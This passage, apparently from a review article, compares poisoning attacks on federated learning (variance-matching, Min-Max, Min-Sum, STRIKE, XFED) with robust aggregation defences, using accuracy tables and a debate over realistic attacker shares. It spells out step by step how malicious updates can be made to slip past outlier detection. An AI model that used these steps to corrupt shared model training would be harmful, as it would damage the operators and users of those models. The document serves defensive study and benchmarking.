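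Mahdavi and colleagues also describe a cosine of 0.07 as comparable to random noise. But random vectors with 220,000 entries, the number each ViT-Small client sends, have cosines of about 0.002 in either direction. If 12 attackers in the model round sent updates of normal length with a cosine of 0.071, they would shift the average by about 0.024 in the chosen direction every round, about 19 times the honest noise in that direction. This may or may not damage a model, since the study measured only the cosine and not the accuracy of a model trained under this attack.

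Mahdavi and colleagues' tests of TinyGuard included noise, scaling, reversed updates and wrong labels, but not the variance-matching attack. In the model round, if the entries of μ are normally distributed, the L1 norm is about 113 for an honest update and 117 for a variance-matching one at z = 1, so TinyGuard would probably flag the attack. At z = 0.94, the two norms match, and TinyGuard's published algorithm would accept all 12 attackers, who would shift the average by 0.22. Mahdavi and colleagues leave formal bounds against adaptive attackers to future work, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of mathematical impossibility.

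### Optimised shifts

Baruch and colleagues chose z with a formula based on the number of clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead search for the largest shift that keeps an update among the honest ones. Their attackers send the mean honest update plus γp, where p is a fixed direction and γ sets the strength. They propose two limits on γ for attackers who don't know the server's rule:

- Min-Max allows the malicious update to be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
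- Min-Sum adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all honest ones, and allows this sum to be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest client.

The attacker starts with a large γ and repeatedly halves the step size to find the limit. In the model round, both attacks produce a shift of length about 1, the same as z = 1. With the 50 clients and 10 attackers that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used for CIFAR-10, the two published versions of the formula give z = 0.47 and z = 0.25. The search therefore lets attackers push two to four times as far as the formula does on data like the model round's.

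The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy when a fifth of the clients were malicious and knew neither the rule nor the honest clients' updates. Without attackers, accuracy was 66 to 68 per cent on CIFAR-10, where clients had similar data, and 77 to 87 per cent on FEMNIST, where their data differed.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, variance-matching | CIFAR-10, Min-Max | CIFAR-10, Min-Sum | FEMNIST, variance-matching | FEMNIST, Min-Max | FEMNIST, Min-Sum |
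|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 10.2 | 79.5 | 61.4 |
| Bulyan | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 20.5 | 18.7 | 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Median of each parameter | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 16.6 |

An attacker who stays within the range of honest distances can therefore do serious damage, at least with this many malicious clients. Seeing the honest updates helped surprisingly little. An attack tailored to Multi-Krum that could see all of them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36.8 points, only about five more than Min-Max did without seeing them.

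The direction of the shift mattered at least as much as the optimisation. When attackers tailored their shift to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, subtracting a multiple of σ_j from every parameter lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while shifting directly against the mean honest update lowered it by only 14.2. On MNIST with Krum, shifting directly against the mean raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Shifting against only the signs of the mean lowered it by 24.1 points.

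Min-Max also did less damage when attackers could not take part in every round. When the server drew only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients per round, the attack lowered accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 38.7 with the trimmed mean, and by 14.5 instead of 31.7 with Multi-Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to many rounds having hardly any attackers. That is probably only part of the reason, since about 8 per cent of randomly drawn rounds have no attacker and another 27 per cent have just one.

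### Unequal data

Min-Max and Min-Sum can both push malicious updates further from the mean when honest clients differ more. Suppose two of the 39 honest clients in the model round have unusual data, so that their updates deviate from the mean by 2.83 instead of 1, in unrelated directions. These two updates are then 4 apart, and under either attack the malicious updates can deviate by about 2.8 instead of about 1 and still stay within the range of honest distances. A server that uses the median and the MAD would widen its limits much less, but it might remove the two honest clients.

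Attackers can also exploit skewed honest values. Suppose 27 of the 39 honest clients send 0 for some parameter and 12 send 1, so the honest mean is 0.31. If the 12 attackers also send 0, then 39 of the 51 clients send 0, and the 12 honest clients who sent 1 look like outliers. A rule that discards them returns 0, an error of 0.31. The plain average would be 0.24, an error of 0.07, so the defence causes most of the error even though the attackers sent the same value as most honest clients.

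Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, found this kind of lopsidedness when training on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and unequal data. Many honest updates formed a dense group some distance from the mean of all honest updates. Their attack, STRIKE, hides malicious updates in that group.

1. The attacker computes the mean and the median of each parameter across the honest updates. The line from the mean to the median points towards the dense group.
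2. It selects the n − 2f honest updates that lie farthest along this line, where f is the number of attackers. With 12 attackers among 51 clients, it selects 27.
3. It starts from the mean of the selected updates and moves each parameter farther away from the overall honest mean, in proportion to the spread within the group.
4. It stops when the malicious update would be farther from a selected update than any two selected updates are from each other.

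The 27 selected clients and the 12 attackers add up to 39, the number of honest clients the server expects. The attacker needs to see all honest updates, a stronger assumption than in Baruch and colleagues' attack, but doesn't need to know the defence.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, variance-matching | CIFAR-10, Min-Max | CIFAR-10, STRIKE | FEMNIST, variance-matching | FEMNIST, Min-Max | FEMNIST, STRIKE |
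|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 57.9 | 59.4 | 42.9 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 22.1 |
| Median of each parameter | 49.2 | 57.3 | 48.3 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| Centered clipping | 63.1 | 59.4 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 18.9 |
| DnC | 61.6 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 17.6 |

STRIKE was the strongest of seven attacks against all seven rules on all three datasets, although some margins on CIFAR-10 were smaller than the variation between runs. The FEMNIST results are the most worrying for outlier tests, because DnC withstood every earlier attack there but reached only 17.6 per cent accuracy under STRIKE. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, three rules that first mix each update with its nearest neighbours reached only 39 to 40 per cent accuracy under STRIKE, compared with 54 to 69 per cent under the other attacks tested. Liu and colleagues also found that STRIKE's lead over other attacks shrank as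 clients' data became more alike.

The effect of unequal data on attacks in general is less clear. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that every attack they tested reduced accuracy more as data became more unequal. Mouri and colleagues, who created unequal data by the same published scheme, found the opposite. They note that accuracy without attackers also falls when data are unequal, so there is less accuracy to lose. A model whose accuracy falls from 60 to 30 per cent loses fewer points than one whose accuracy falls from 90 to 50, but it ends up less accurate. Reporting only the loss can therefore make unequal data look safer than they are.

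### Attackers who do not communicate

The attacks described so far usually have all malicious clients send the same vector, which requires them to exchange data or take orders from a central computer. Mouri and colleagues argue that coordinating hundreds of thousands of phones would be expensive and easy to detect. In their attack, XFED, each malicious client works alone.

1. The client trains honestly on its own data.
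2. It records how the shared model has changed from round to round, and takes the median and the MAD of these changes for each parameter.
3. It adds λ times the MAD to the median, with λ = 4 in the main experiments, and uses the length of the resulting vector as the size of its shift.
4. It shifts its trained model by that length, either towards the model with all parameters at zero or against the signs of its parameters.

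The attackers estimate how much deviation the server will accept, using the same robust statistics as many defences. In the model round, the shift is about 1.07 long. If it is perpendicular to the honest update, the malicious update is 1.77 long, a quarter longer than an honest one. A norm test would catch that in the model round, but probably not among clients whose update lengths vary by 10 per cent. Twelve such attackers shift the average by 0.25 per round, about as much as 12 coordinated attackers at z = 1.

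The attackers can push in the same direction without communicating because every client starts from the same shared model. The paper defines the vector that attackers reverse as the whole trained model, rather than the change made in one round. The attackers' trained models are almost identical, so their shifts are too. The direction of these shifts also persists from round to round because the shared model changes slowly.

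Mouri and colleagues tested XFED mostly with 20 per cent of the clients malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on MNIST, where accuracy without attackers was about 95 per cent. The XFED results are for the version that pushes towards zero. The FLTrust defence compares each update with one the server computes on its own small, clean dataset.

| Rule | XFED | Min-Max | Variance-matching |
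|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| Median of each parameter | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 5.3 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

SignGuard did no better than plain averaging against XFED, although it almost completely stopped the variance-matching attack in the SignGuard paper's tests. Moving parameters towards zero raises some and lowers others, so it can leave the counts of positive and negative entries that SignGuard checks unchanged. Multi-Krum and the two rules that work parameter by parameter limited the damage to 12 to 15 points. Per-round defences therefore differ greatly in how much damage they let a hidden attacker do, and a claim about all of them is likely to be wrong.

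XFED broke SignGuard and four other defences on MNIST with only 5 per cent of clients malicious. It also beat the other attacks in most tests with 50,000 clients, where the server sampled 500 per round. PoisonedFL, which keeps a fixed direction but uses fake clients, did worse here than in its original experiments. It lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points with Multi-Krum and 6.9 with SignGuard.

Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust if the server can collect clean data. If it can't, they recommend Multi-Krum, provided fewer than 20 per cent of clients are malicious. FLTrust depends heavily on the quality of the clean dataset. When they made that dataset's classes more unbalanced, FLTrust's accuracy on a dataset of customers' purchases fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent.

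### Realistic shares of attackers

All of these losses come from scenarios in which attackers control a substantial share of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for systems with many phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of the clients. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, these would cost more than $6 billion. Taking over other people's phones instead would require malware that escapes detection and engineers who keep up with changes to the training software. An attacker with such access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

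By one estimate, attackers could control at most 0.01 per cent of clients if they need to manipulate updates directly, and 0.1 per cent if they only mislabel training data. At 0.01 per cent, with 51 clients per round, only about one round in 200 contains an attacker. The plain average then moves by a mean of 0.0001 per round at z = 1, compared with 0.24 when 12 of the 51 clients are malicious.

The experiments used 1,000 to 34,000 clients, and the server drew 25 to 50 of them per round. At these realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point with norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1 per cent of clients malicious, the loss was below 1 point in most settings. A longer test ran the strongest attack on each rule for 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, to see whether small shifts would add up. Multi-Krum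 and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than 5 points. This is the most direct evidence that slow poisoning fails when attackers rarely take part.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also describe plain averaging as highly robust in practice, but the evidence is weaker. For FEMNIST with 0.01 per cent of clients malicious, they report a fall in accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent in the introduction but a loss of about 2 points in a later section. They also use the highest accuracy reached at any time during training. Their attackers multiply an update by a factor such as 10²⁰ under plain averaging, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a single such client prevents any further learning. High accuracy under this measure may only mean that the model was already well trained when an attacker first took part. A server that keeps earlier models and detects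 the collapse can restore a good one, but the protection then comes from that check rather than from averaging.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They argue that malware could infect a large share of phones without coordination between them, as past malware campaigns have shown. This addresses the point about coordination costs, but not the estimate of how many phones an attacker can take over. The smallest share of compromised clients they tested was 1 per cent, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, so both sets of results can be right.

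An attacker can also gain a large share of clients by creating fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator blocks fake accounts, and think an operator who can't has a more urgent problem than poisoning. Whether a share of 0.01 per cent is realistic therefore depends largely on how well the operator verifies its clients.

The estimate doesn't apply to small groups of organisations. One compromised hospital among 20 is 5 per cent of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained systems, but contracts do not prevent faults. Their study also leaves out backdoors, where an attacker can gain from very few successful rounds.

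### An experiment to settle the dispute

Researchers currently cannot combine these results, because the same attack gives very different numbers in different experiments. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments on FEMNIST, Min-Max lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum from 86.6 to 7.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues report 68 per cent accuracy for the same attack, rule and dataset. The teams also measure accuracy differently. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best model from all of training, while Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which makes a late collapse visible.

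A decisive experiment would run the same attacks against all defences, with the same models, data splits and shares of attackers. The attacks should include noise and scaling at several strengths, variance-matching at several values of z, Min-Max, STRIKE and XFED, plus an attack designed against each defence. The share of attackers should range from zero to 20 per cent. In some runs all clients should take part in every round, while in others the server should draw a few from thousands. Training has to last long enough for small shifts to add up. A benchmark such as *SoK* (2025), which covers poisoning attacks and defences, could be a starting point.

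For each run, researchers should report recall, the false positive rate and final accuracy together. They also need two reference runs, one with plain averaging and one in which the server knows the attackers and excludes them. If a per-round test misses most attackers but final accuracy stays close to that of the run that excludes them all, the missed attackers do little harm and the test is good enough. If recall is low and accuracy falls well below that run's, the test fails against hidden attackers. High recall with low accuracy would suggest that wrongly removing honest clients caused the loss, and clipping should then do better on the same data. Running sums and momentum would be worth using if they recovered the accuracy lost with per-round tests without removing clients whose data are merely unusual.
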